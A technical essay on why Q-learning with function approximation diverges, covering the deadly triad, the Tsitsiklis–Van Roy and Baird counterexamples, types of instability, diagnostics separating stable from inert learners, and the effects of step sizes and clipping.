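# Stabilising Q-learning without stopping it from learning

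## How Q-learning works and why it can diverge

Q-learning, introduced by Chris Watkins in 1989, is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The program estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as rewards come in. The original method stores the estimates in a table, with one number for every combination of situation and action, and researchers have proved that these numbers converge to the correct values. Few practical problems fit in such a table, so researchers replace it with a formula that has adjustable weights, now usually a neural network. The proofs no longer apply then, and a network's estimates can climb to thousands of times the largest total reward possible in the environment.

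Most of the simple remedies for divergence shrink, delay or skip updates. Taken to the extreme, any of these prevents both divergence and learning, because the estimates stop changing. A stabilising technique should therefore be judged by how much of the learning signal it preserves, meaning the part of each update that moves the estimates towards correct values or a better ranking of the actions. Judging this requires knowing fairly precisely what goes wrong in the updates.

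### Learning with a table

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent (the program) observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a next state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. Later rewards count for less because a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy can act optimally, without a model of the environment, by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

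After every step, Q-learning changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves. The term r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is the target, and the bracket, the target minus the current estimate, is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate at the next state is 10 and γ is 0.9. Then the target is 10 and the TD error is 5, so with α = 0.1 the entry moves from 5 to 5.5. Only 1 of the 10 in the target is real reward, and the other 9 come from the learner's own estimate at s′. Using the learner's own estimate in the target is called bootstrapping.

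The target contains a maximum over actions, so it assumes an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The actual agent must also try other actions to learn about them. It commonly follows an epsilon-greedy policy, which takes a uniformly random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about one policy from data produced by another. Experience replay makes the data differ further from the policy being learned. The learner stores its transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, so much of the data comes from policies the agent stopped using long ago.

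With a table, none of this does lasting damage. Let e be the largest error in the table. The best estimate at s′ is then wrong by at most e, and the discount shrinks that error, so on average every target is wrong by at most γe. Each update pulls one entry towards a target with a smaller worst-case error and leaves the others alone. With γ = 0.9, once every entry has had enough updates, the worst error has fallen to about 0.9e, and later to 0.81e. This argument requires step sizes that fall at a suitable rate, to average out the noise, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The agent can try them in any proportion. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that function approximation takes away this freedom.

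This convergence result has been standard since the early 1990s. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved it in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. He justifies the effort by pointing to several published convergence proofs in the field that have serious gaps, and to one major result that was wrong.

### Function approximation and the deadly triad

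Function approximation replaces the table with a function Q_w(s, a) that has far fewer weights w than there are entries to store. The corresponding update is

w ← w + α δ ∇Q_w(s, a)

where δ is the TD error and ∇Q_w(s, a) is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the current estimate fastest. This is a semi-gradient update. It follows the gradient of the current estimate only and treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on w as well. In the linear case Q_w(s, a) is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action, and the gradient is just the list of those features.

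States now share weights, so an update at one state changes the estimates at others. The weights are shared for this reason, since the agent will never visit most states. But s′ often resembles s, and when it does, an update that raises the estimate at s also raises the estimate at s′, which raises the next target.

In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". With function approximation, updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for neighbouring states. If one of those is the next state, s′, bootstrapping feeds the change back into the target for the first state. When this makes the estimate at s′ too high, an agent that follows the policy it is learning about soon reaches s′, receives less reward than predicted and lowers the estimate.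 Off-policy data can remove this correction, because the learner may use the estimate at s′ repeatedly while hardly ever updating it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain that the feedback loop is harmless when the agent updates the values it bootstraps on as often as it uses them.

Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are each hard to give up. Without function approximation, the learner can't handle large problems. Without bootstrapping, it has to wait for complete, noisy sums of reward. If it learns purely on-policy, it can't use replay, old logs or demonstrations by others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network for Q, keeps all three.

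### The matrix that settles the linear case

For linear function approximation and a fixed target policy, a short calculation shows whether the updates run away. Averaged over the data, the semi-gradient update is

w ← w + α(b − Aw), with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ

Φ is the feature matrix, with one row for each state (or each state-action pair, for Q-values), and Φᵀ is its transpose. D is a diagonal matrix that holds the share of updates each state receives. P holds the transition probabilities between states under the policy being evaluated, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount. The vector b = ΦᵀDr combines the average rewards r, weighted by the features. The update has its fixed point where Aw = b, at w* = A⁻¹b.

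Subtract w* from both sides and the distance to the fixed point obeys a simple rule: each update multiplies it by I − αA. Along a direction in which A has eigenvalue λ, the multiplier is 1 − αλ. If all eigenvalues have positive real parts, a small enough α makes every such factor smaller than one in size, and the fixed point attracts. If even one eigenvalue has a negative real part, its factor exceeds one in size for every positive α, and the fixed point repels. The rewards sit in b and have no say in this. (Some authors define A with the opposite sign, which turns the condition round.)

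On-policy data always pass the test. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, derive this from the middle part of the formula, D(I − γP), whose diagonal entries are positive and whose other entries are zero or negative. If each row sum of such a matrix plus the matching column sum is positive, and the features contain no redundancy, then A is positive definite and all its eigenvalues have positive real parts. The row sums are positive whatever the data, because the probabilities in each row of P sum to one and γ is below one. The column sum for a state equals its share of the updates minus γ times the share of updates that bootstrap on it. When the data come from the target policy, the two shares are equal in the long run, so the column sum is (1 − γ) times the state's share, which is positive. When the data come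 from elsewhere, a state can serve as a bootstrap target far more often than it receives updates, which makes its column sum negative.

In Q-learning itself, P describes the greedy policy, which changes whenever the weights change the ranking of actions, so A is fixed only while the ranking stays the same. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), the general behaviour of Q-learning is not fully understood even with linear features.

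### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a minimal example of divergence in the 1990s. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w. Setting w = 0 gives exactly the right values, so the divergence isn't caused by an approximator too simple to represent them. The discount is 0.9, and the learner updates both states equally often.

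Suppose w starts at 10 and α = 0.1. At state 1 the target is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the estimate is 10, so the TD error is 8 and w rises by 0.8. At state 2 the target is again 18 but the estimate is 20, so the TD error is −2. The feature there is 2, so w falls by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. Together the updates move w from 10 to about 10.4, away from the true value. Because both updates are proportional to w, the next pair moves it further.

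The matrix A is here a single number:

A = ½ · 1 · (1 − 2γ) + ½ · 2 · (2 − 2γ) = (5 − 6γ)/2

At γ = 0.9, A is −0.2, and the expected update multiplies w by 1 + 0.2α. With α = 0.1, the weight doubles about every 35 updates, and a thousand updates take it from 10 to roughly 4 billion. With α = 0.01, doubling takes about 350 updates. A smaller step only slows the divergence, as Sutton and colleagues remark of the same example. A is positive when γ is below 5/6, so a lower γ would have prevented the divergence.

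Sutton and colleagues show how equal updates to the two states can arise naturally, even though an agent that always went right would end up in state 2 for good. In their example, the agent can go left to state 1 or right to state 2 from either state, and it picks at random while trying to learn the value of always going right. It learns only from its moves to the right, and half of those start from each state.

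An agent that actually went right every time would leave state 1 after one step and make nearly all its updates at state 2, where A = 4(1 − γ) = 0.4 and w shrinks towards zero. On-policy sampling therefore fixes the example, but sampling that is only close to on-policy can also work. If state 1 receives a share d of the updates, then A = 0.4 − 1.2d, which stays positive as long as d is below one third. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general result that the middle matrix stays positive definite when the data is close enough to on-policy. A becomes negative when state 1 receives a larger share. For the same two states, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, obtains A ≈ −0.97 with 99% of the weight on state 1 and a discount of 0.99.

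Removing either of the other two members of the triad also makes the example converge, even with equal sampling. If each state has its own weight, as in a table, A becomes a two-by-two matrix with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.05, both positive. The estimate for state 2 decays on its own, and the estimate for state 1 then decays with it. If we instead keep the single weight but replace the bootstrapped target with the actual sum of rewards, which is zero, the term with γ disappears. A is then 2.5, and w falls faster than in any other version.

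Leemon Baird had published a more elaborate counterexample in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a version with six states arranged in a star. The five outer states all lead to the central one, which leads to itself. Rewards are again zero, and the learner updates all states equally often. Baird's linear approximator has seven weights for these six values, so it could store every value independently, as a table would. It diverges anyway, because one of the weights contributes to all six estimates and counts double at the centre. Spare capacity therefore does not prevent divergence if an update at one state still changes the estimate at another. Baird's counterexamples covered both linear Q-learning and the evaluation of a fixed policy, and they showed that the convergence of the tabular algorithm does not carry over to linear approximation.

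### Four things that go by the name of instability

Papers on the subject use "unstable" for several different faults. They have different causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

**Unbounded divergence** occurs in the two-state example, where the weights grow without limit. Baird's result long led people to think this was more inevitable for Q-learning than it is. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that the expected squared size of the weights in linear Q-learning falls to a bounded level, with no change to the algorithm, if the agent explores only a little and otherwise follows a smoothed version of the greedy policy that stops depending on the size of the weights once they are large. The result probably holds because the agent's data then come almost entirely from the policy whose values it is learning, which nearly removes the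 off-policy part of the triad. Liu, Xie and Zhang also show that Q-learning reaches the optimal values in a table, but with linear features the theorem guarantees only that it reaches a bounded region, not that the values there are any good.

**Soft divergence** means that the estimates exceed any attainable return but do not grow without bound. Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced the term for deep Q-networks that play Atari games, and they count any estimate beyond 100 as soft divergence. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They saw a lot of soft divergence in their experiments but no unbounded divergence. A variant of the two-state example suggests how estimates can recover. If the learner also adjusts a second weight u and estimates the values as w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the estimates first grow rapidly as before, then fall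 and converge to zero. The threshold of 100 is lenient, because realistic values in these games are much smaller and a network whose estimates are ten times too high can easily stay under it.

In **chattering**, the weights stay bounded but never settle, because each new set of estimates changes the greedy policy, and the new policy produces data that change the estimates back. Researchers have known about this since the 1990s from SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning that bootstraps on the action the agent takes next. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, stress that chattering persists even when the step size decays. With an epsilon-greedy policy, there may be no fixed point for the weights to converge to, however small the steps become.

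*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) illustrates the mechanism with a small example. From the start, an agent can go left through states B and D, earning 0 in total, or right through C and E, earning 2. The true values are 0 at B, 1 at D, 2 at C and 3 at E, but the approximator uses one estimate for both B and E and another for both C and D. While the agent goes left, it learns the correct values of B and D. This sets the estimate for C to 1, which is higher than the 0 at B, so the agent switches to the right. There it learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. The estimate for B is now also 3, so the agent switches back to the left, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The agent's estimates are correct for every state it visits under the current policy, but wrong for the unvisited states on which its next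 decision depends. This version has no bootstrapping and uses on-policy data, so the remedies for the deadly triad do not prevent this oscillation.

Young and Sutton then reorder the rewards on the left path so that D is worth −1. While the agent goes left, the estimates are 0 for B and −1 for C. While it goes right, they are 3 for B and 2 for C. B has the higher estimate in both cases, so the agent prefers left. The chattering has stopped and the estimates for the visited states are exact, but the agent takes the worse path forever. Monitoring only the learner's stability would not reveal this problem.

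Proofs that SARSA settles at a point assume that the policy responds only weakly to changes in the estimates. Zhang and colleagues show that for a softmax policy, the usual smoothed alternative to a greedy one, this assumption can force the policy to stay close to random when the weights also have a fixed limit. In that case, the learner is stable because its estimates have little effect on which actions it chooses.

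**Overestimation** comes from the max operator and can arise from noise alone. Suppose a state has two actions, both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least one estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 instead of 0. With ten such actions, it averages almost 1. Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so bootstrapping passes the excess to the preceding state. If every state has two such actions and the noise persists, the excess accumulates until the average estimate reaches 4.5 for γ = 0.9, or 49.5 for γ = 0.99, although every true value is 0.

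Overestimated values can be badly wrong yet stable. In a table, the noise in the estimates fades as the step sizes fall, and so does the bias it causes. With function approximation, overestimation and divergence can worsen each other, because an inflated target also raises the estimates of neighbouring states. Van Hasselt and colleagues found less soft divergence in networks that corrected for the bias. The usual correction is double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to pick the best-looking action and takes that action's value from another set, often from a target network, a delayed copy of the main one. An error then carries over in full only if both sets share it. How much the bias harms behaviour depends on how evenly it affects the actions in a state. If it raised all their values by the same amount, their ranking would not change and the agent would act as before, but noise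 is usually largest for the actions that the agent has tried least.

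## Telling a stable learner from one that has stopped learning

Setting the step size α to zero would end the divergence in the two-state example. The weight would stay at 10 and the estimates at 10 and 20, but the estimates would remain wrong by 10 and 20 whatever data arrived. Any learner that makes no updates has bounded values, so boundedness alone can't be the goal, even though it is much easier to demonstrate than learning.

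The two-state example also can't reveal the flaw in a method that drives every weight to zero, because the true values are all zero and the method gets them exactly right. If state 2 gave a reward of 1 at every step, the true values would be 9 for state 1 and 10 for state 2, and the method would be wrong by those amounts.

### Three forms of safety by inaction

Safety by inaction means that a learner is stable only because it barely updates, or that an agent is harmless only because it barely acts. The learner's parameters may not change, its value estimates may collapse to zero, or the agent may never try anything unfamiliar.

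A network whose parameters hardly change keeps roughly the estimates it had at random initialisation. These are usually small, well inside any bound on the values, and the greedy policy based on them is arbitrary. A tiny step size can cause this, as can a rule that clips or skips most updates.

When the values collapse to zero, the weights may move a great deal and the training loss may fall, which looks like learning. For an agent that has never met a reward, zero is even a consistent answer. The target is 0 + γ × 0 = 0, so the TD error vanishes on every transition in the buffer. But if every estimate is zero, all actions tie and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. (Strong weight penalties can produce such vacuous solutions even when there are rewards to learn from.)

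It is harder to notice when an agent keeps to familiar behaviour, because it may update normally and its estimates may be accurate for the few things it does. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes simulated tennis players that settled into defensive play and won often, with tactics no real player would use. The paper attributes this to a penalty of 1 for losing a point, combined with the greater risk of attacking shots, so a stabilising technique need not be involved. In *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Defazio and Graepel (2014) similarly found that their agents for the Atari game Seaquest tended to take the submarine to the bottom of the screen, the safest place. One agent, which minimised the time to the next reward instead of maximising discounted reward, stayed near the top, where there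 was more to collect.

### How small changes preserve the policy and the data

How far the estimates have to move before the agent acts differently depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Let m be the greedy action's estimate and g the gap, so that every other estimate is at most m − g. If one or more updates together change each Q-value in this state by less than g/2, the greedy action's estimate is still above m − g/2 and every other estimate is still below m − g/2, so the greedy action is the same. With estimates of 5.0 and 4.6, changes of less than 0.2 leave the choice as it was, but changes of exactly 0.2 can make the two actions tie at 4.8.

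*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this inequality state by state. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) applies it to the distance between the estimates and the optimal values, so the greedy policy is optimal in every state if every estimate is off by less than half the smallest gap in the whole problem. The bound means that sufficiently small noise won't change the greedy policy, but this is as true of an arbitrary policy at random initialisation as it is of a good policy near the correct values.

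The bound concerns the total change, so slow learning can still change the policy. If each update moves an estimate by at most 0.001, the choice between actions with estimates of 5.0 and 4.6 can't flip in fewer than 200 updates, but it can flip later. If the changes also shrink by 1% each time, all future changes to each estimate add up to at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and the choice never flips. Large changes don't guarantee a new policy, since they may raise all the estimates in a state equally.

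Suppose the changes stay within the bound in every state the agent visits, and its exploration rule is fixed. The agent then chooses actions with the same probabilities as before, so it visits the same states in the same proportions and fills the buffer with more transitions of the same kind. Further training makes the estimates for those transitions more precise, but it adds no rewards from untried actions. The estimates for untried actions can still change through shared weights, but without any evidence about those actions, and nothing in this loop makes the estimates change enough to cross the gap.

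Random exploration weakens the loop but doesn't reliably break it. Atari agents can have 18 actions, so with ε = 0.05 the chance that an agent takes five particular non-greedy actions in a row is (0.05/18)⁵, or about one in six trillion. In Seaquest the submarine has to surface for air and then dive again, and Defazio and Graepel found that epsilon-greedy exploration did not produce that sequence. They speculated that the noise from large steps in the weights contributed far more to exploration than the random actions did. If they are right, shrinking the steps to stabilise the learner also removes much of its exploration.

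### What the Atari experiments of 2018 measured

The experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues are still a useful baseline because they varied each member of the deadly triad separately. They tested every combination of four bootstrap targets, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the replay buffer, for a total of 336 settings. They ran each setting three times on each of 57 Atari games, or about 57,000 runs. Each run lasted roughly 20 million frames, which is too short to reach the best attainable scores but long enough to observe how the values behave. The main statistic was the largest absolute Q-value, which they compared with the threshold of 100.

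Estimates often climbed past a million before falling back below 100, though no run produced unbounded values. The share of runs that softly diverged depended heavily on the kind of target: 61% with plain Q-learning, 33% with inverse double Q-learning and about 10% with ordinary double Q-learning. Inverse double Q-learning picks the next action with the target network but takes its value from the network in training, so it reduces overestimation without the delay that a target network adds to the values. Ordinary double Q-learning takes the value from the target network, which keeps that delay. Overestimation and immediate feedback through the target therefore both seem to contribute to soft divergence.

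The other factors changed the rates as follows.

| Change in the setting | Kind of target | Share of runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Return length from 1 to 10 steps | Q-learning | 94% to 21% |
| Small to larger networks | Q-learning | 53% to 67% |
| Weakest to strongest prioritisation | Q-learning | 52% to 77% |
| Weakest to strongest prioritisation | Double Q-learning | 2% to 23% |

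A ten-step return adds up ten real rewards before it bootstraps, so less of the target comes from the learner's own estimates. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the training data further from what the current policy would produce. An importance-sampling correction, which gives less weight to the oversampled transitions, lowered the rate by up to ten percentage points. The result for network size surprised Van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less.

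They also compared the value estimates with how well the agents played. Settings without soft divergence scored well more often, and agents with unrealistic values usually played poorly. But some Q-learning agents had values of around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum, yet played reasonably well, apparently because they still ranked the actions correctly. The largest networks had the most unrealistic values under Q-learning, but the best scores also came from large networks. Choosing the kind of target by stability alone would have ruled out the single best setting, which used ten-step returns, a large network, uniform replay and plain Q-learning targets, because plain Q-learning had by far the highest rate of soft divergence overall.

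A threshold of 100 can't detect a learner that has learned nothing. An untrained, randomly initialised network would show no soft divergence in any of the 57 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, even the best setting scored 0.0%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. A network that predicted zero everywhere would score about as well there, and its values would look ideal.

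Reported rates of divergence vary widely between studies. In 2014, Defazio and Graepel used linear approximation on 55 Atari games and saw Q-learning diverge in about 40% of runs. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) reports divergence in only 0.9% of its experiments. The algorithms, tasks and definitions differ, so the figures don't form a trend. Defazio and Graepel also had agents that made no progress and reached the episode limit with zero reward every time. They excluded both these agents and the diverging runs from their comparison, so Q-learning's average score, 82% of SARSA's, doesn't include either kind of failure.

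### Interacting sources of instability

More recent work looks beyond the size of the values to faults that may never push them over a threshold. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Peking University, distinguishes three sources of instability that feed into one another: the construction of the target, noise in the estimates, and the growth of a few extreme weights.

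The fault in the target starts with a positive reward. A typical Q-network processes the state in shared layers and then has a separate output for each action, so a reward that raises the estimate for action a in state s also raises the estimate for a in the similar next state s′. Action a then tends to have the highest estimate in s′, which raises the next target for s. If this happens every time, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the limit is 100, which is also the threshold for soft divergence. An action that earns 1 once and nothing afterwards could therefore have an estimate approaching 100 without ever crossing that threshold.

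As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the best-looking action at s′ was the action the agent had just taken at s. In the game Alien, this happened much more often than chance would suggest. This is weak evidence at most, since the same move is often right several moments in a row. They then tried forbidding the target from reusing the same action after a positive reward. This clearly helped in Alien, but it made little difference in Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout, where the agent sometimes did slightly better without the restriction. Chen and colleagues suggest that where rewards are sparser, some of this self-reinforcement strengthens a weak learning signal. The restriction may therefore remove part of what the agent learns from in those games.

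Noise in the estimates matters most where action gaps are small, because it can change the greedy action there even when it is zero on average. The agent then collects different and possibly worse data. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that confusing two actions is more likely when their values are close, but that the wrong choice then does less harm. The mistake can still affect the data the agent collects later. Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging 16 networks.

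Chen and colleagues propose a measure for the weights called the spike ratio, which is the largest absolute weight in a layer divided by the 99th percentile of that layer's absolute weights. If 99% of the weights are no larger than 0.05 and the largest is 0.3, the ratio is 6. The ratio rose when the learner made more updates per step in the environment, especially in the layers after the image-processing part of the network. Chen and colleagues take a high ratio as a sign of lost plasticity, the ability to keep fitting new targets, and their program resets any layer whose ratio exceeds 6.0. The benefit was again clear only in Alien, and they warn that a reset can destroy useful structure. A low ratio doesn't show that a network has learned anything, since a layer whose initial weights are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 has a ratio of about 1.01 before any training.

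Their full agent had the best median score of twelve methods on a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows only 100,000 steps of play. An earlier agent, BBF, had a higher mean, at 2.25 times the human score compared with 1.80 for theirs. Most of the ablations changed one component at a time, so they are stronger evidence that there are separate faults than that those faults interact.

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked which signs in an individual run precede failure. They trained 612 agents on simulated walking robots, mostly with soft actor-critic, a relative of Q-learning in which a second network chooses continuous movements according to a learned Q-function, the critic. Their program stopped a run when the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ or its average |Q| exceeded 10⁶. On the Walker2d task, with four updates per step, it stopped 31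 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seed. The growth of |Q| during the first 10,000 steps predicted the order in which pairs of runs failed 78% of the time, and 98% on the Ant task. The share of dormant units, which are nearly always inactive, predicted failure no better than chance. On HalfCheetah, critics with more than three quarters of their units dormant kept learning.

Bu and colleagues used very wide critics without normalisation as a stress test. Critics of the usual size never set off the alarm in 24 Walker2d runs of 40,000 steps. Early growth of |Q| warned of divergence, but it had almost no relation to how well an agent eventually performed, with a rank correlation of 0.14. One HalfCheetah run that continued to 200,000 steps lost more than half of its best return without triggering the alarm.

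### A practical test

Five measures together can almost distinguish a stable learner from an inert one, though no single measure can. Each needs to be compared with controls that have learned nothing, and two are enough. The first is a frozen learner, a copy of the network at its random initialisation that acts but never updates. The second predicts zero for every action and breaks ties at random. If the trained agent does no better than these controls on a measure, that measure provides no evidence of learning.

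| Measure | Frozen learner | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest \|Q\| | Usually small, constant | 0 |
| Error against observed returns | Usually about the size of the returns | Exactly the size of the returns |
| States whose greedy action changes | None | None, because all actions tie |
| State coverage | What one arbitrary policy and its random actions reach | What random play reaches |
| Return | That of an arbitrary policy | That of random play |

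**Largest |Q|.** The attainable bound is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. An estimate above it must be wrong, but one below it may still be wrong. The largest discounted return the agent has received is a tighter reference, although it is too low if the agent hasn't yet found the good rewards. Both controls pass this test. The test can't detect a bad ranking of the actions or self-reinforcement that stops at the bound.

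**Error against observed returns.** This test measures accuracy by sampling state-action pairs, following the agent's greedy policy from each, and comparing the discounted sum of rewards with the agent's estimate. The rollouts have to be long: with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, stopping after 1,000 steps leaves out less than 0.005. The error is informative only when compared with the error from always predicting zero. If 99 returns in 100 are 0 and the other is 1, always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of just 0.01 without any learning.

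*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that a smaller TD error, averaged over random outcomes, does not guarantee smaller errors in the values. The TD error is therefore an unreliable substitute for the value error, though it is convenient because the learner already computes it. Suppose two states lead to each other, all rewards are zero and γ is 0.99, so both true values are zero. Estimates of 100 and 100 give a TD error of only −1 in each state. Estimates of 1 and −1 are a hundred times closer to the true values but give larger TD errors, −1.99 and 1.99.

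Even a network that fits the right targets well can give a bad policy. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) trained networks to balance a pole on a cart. In one version, they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Q-values computed from the true dynamics. Only 28% of the training rounds produced a policy that balanced the pole reliably, compared with 3.8% with bootstrapping. When they retrained networks on the same targets from different random starts, the policies varied widely in quality, which correlated with neither training nor validation error. The true Q-values jumped between neighbouring pole angles, and the networks averaged over the jumps, which could reverse the ranking of the actions.

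**Change in the greedy policy.** This is the share of a fixed set of a few thousand states in which the greedy action changes over an interval of, for example, 1,000 updates. A rate of zero at the start of training may mean that changes in the Q-values have not crossed the action gaps. Late in training, it can also mean that the learner has converged. A high rate doesn't prove progress, because a chattering learner keeps changing its policy without improving, and policy churn can reflect noise between actions of nearly equal value. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that an algorithm that widens the action gaps changed its policy less, so comparisons between algorithms should also report the gaps.

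**State coverage** is the number of distinct states the agent has visited, or the number of cells in a coarse grid if the states are images or continuous measurements. It can reveal that an agent stays in familiar states even though its estimates look accurate. But an agent acting at random can visit many states without learning, and one that has found a good route is right to stop exploring. The count also depends on how states are defined. A grid over the agent's position, for example, wouldn't record whether it had ever picked up a key.

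**Return**, the sum of rewards per episode, is the measure closest to the agent's objective, and it should be higher than in both controls over several random seeds. Defazio and Graepel often saw it vary by 50% either way between runs with identical settings. An agent can still earn a high return with a narrow policy. Recordings of their agents showed that most had learned a short sequence of movements with the fire button held down.

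Measuring return also reveals a loss of learning that the size of the values would not show. On Walker2d, Bu and colleagues repeated 32 runs with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer of the critic. The alarm stopped 17 of the original runs and none of the normalised ones, and the normalised critics had smaller values and hardly any dormant units. But in the 15 pairs where neither run set off the alarm, the median return was 85 with normalisation, about a third of the 252 without it. This is one task and 80,000 steps, and the normalised agents might have caught up later.

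## Smaller steps, clipped errors and skipped updates

The simplest stabilising techniques limit how far each update moves the weights, without changing the targets or the network. They take a few lines of code, and most deep Q-learning programs use at least one. Whether they help depends on why the learner diverges.

### Steps that are too large and steps in the wrong direction

Suppose the learner in the two-state example makes all its updates at state 2. Then A = 0.4, and each update multiplies w by 1 − 0.4α. With α = 1, the weight goes from 10 to 6 and then to 3.6. With α = 6, the multiplier is −1.4, so the weight goes from 10 to −14 and then to 19.6. Each update overshoots zero by so much that the error grows. With any positive step size below 5, the error shrinks.

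With several weights, the same reasoning applies along each eigenvector of A. If the eigenvalues are real and positive, the averaged updates converge when α is below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. (A complex eigenvalue λ sets the limit 2Re(λ)/|λ|².) For small steps, the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ halves about every 0.69/(αλ) updates. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size, and the smallest determines how long learning takes. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.01, α has to stay below 0.2, and at α = 0.1 the slow direction needs about 690 updates to halve its error. Cutting α to 0.001 as a precaution raises that to about 69,000.

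With equal updates to both states the multiplier is 1 + 0.2α, so no positive step size cures the divergence.

| Step size α | Updates to halve w (all updates at state 2) | Updates to double w (equal updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 173 | 347 |
| 0.001 | 1,733 | 3,466 |

A smaller step delays correct learning by the same factor as it delays divergence.

Shrinking the step size over time doesn't prevent this growth either. With α = 1/t at update t, a typical schedule in convergence proofs for tabular Q-learning, the weight in the divergent version still grows without limit, though only about 17-fold in a million updates. If α starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 1% per update, the weight grows from 10 and levels off at about 73, but only because all the step sizes add up to 10.

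In practice it can be hard to find a step small enough. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) tested an older actor-critic method that learned to control simulated robots from one transition at a time. It diverged even with a step size of 10⁻¹¹. The method also had unscaled inputs and accumulated past gradients, which can make single updates enormous, so the divergence doesn't prove that the updates pointed the wrong way. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the same kind of learner diverged on 35 of 50 control tasks, even with the best of the 30 configurations tried on each task.

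### Clipping errors, gradients and rewards

TD-error clipping replaces the TD error δ in the update with the nearest number between −1 and 1. This is equivalent to replacing the squared-error loss with the Huber loss, which is δ²/2 when |δ| ≤ 1 and |δ| − 1/2 otherwise. DeepMind's original deep Q-network of 2015 clipped its errors this way.

In the two-state example, clipping stops the divergence. At w = 10, it turns the errors of 8 and −2 into 1 and −1. Because the feature at state 2 is 2, the second update is twice as large as the first, and w falls. It settles at 2.5, where the update from state 1 raises w by α × 1 and the update from state 2 lowers it by α × 0.5 × 2. The estimates are then 2.5 and 5, although both true values are 0. A learner that starts at w = 0.1 climbs to the same point. With a clipping threshold of 10, w would settle at 25, so the estimates here depend on the threshold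 and not on the rewards.

Even this depends on how the updates are divided between the states. If state 1 receives more than two thirds of them, the clipped updates increase the weight w on average, however large it is. The weight then grows by a fixed amount per update instead of a fixed percentage.

Gradient-norm clipping shortens the whole update when the gradient, averaged over a batch of transitions, is longer than some limit. The gradient is cut to that limit and keeps its direction. This is usually an advantage, but in the two-state example the direction is wrong. With α = 0.1, a limit of 1 and equal numbers of transitions from both states in each batch, w grows from 10 to 110 in a thousand updates. Without clipping, it would reach 4 billion.

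Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, has a similar effect. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradient keeps the same sign, the result is close to 1 whatever the gradient's size, so the weight moves by about α per update. With α = 0.001, w would go from 10 to only about 11 in a thousand updates. But the division also enlarges small gradients, so a weight close to its correct value can drift away at the same speed.

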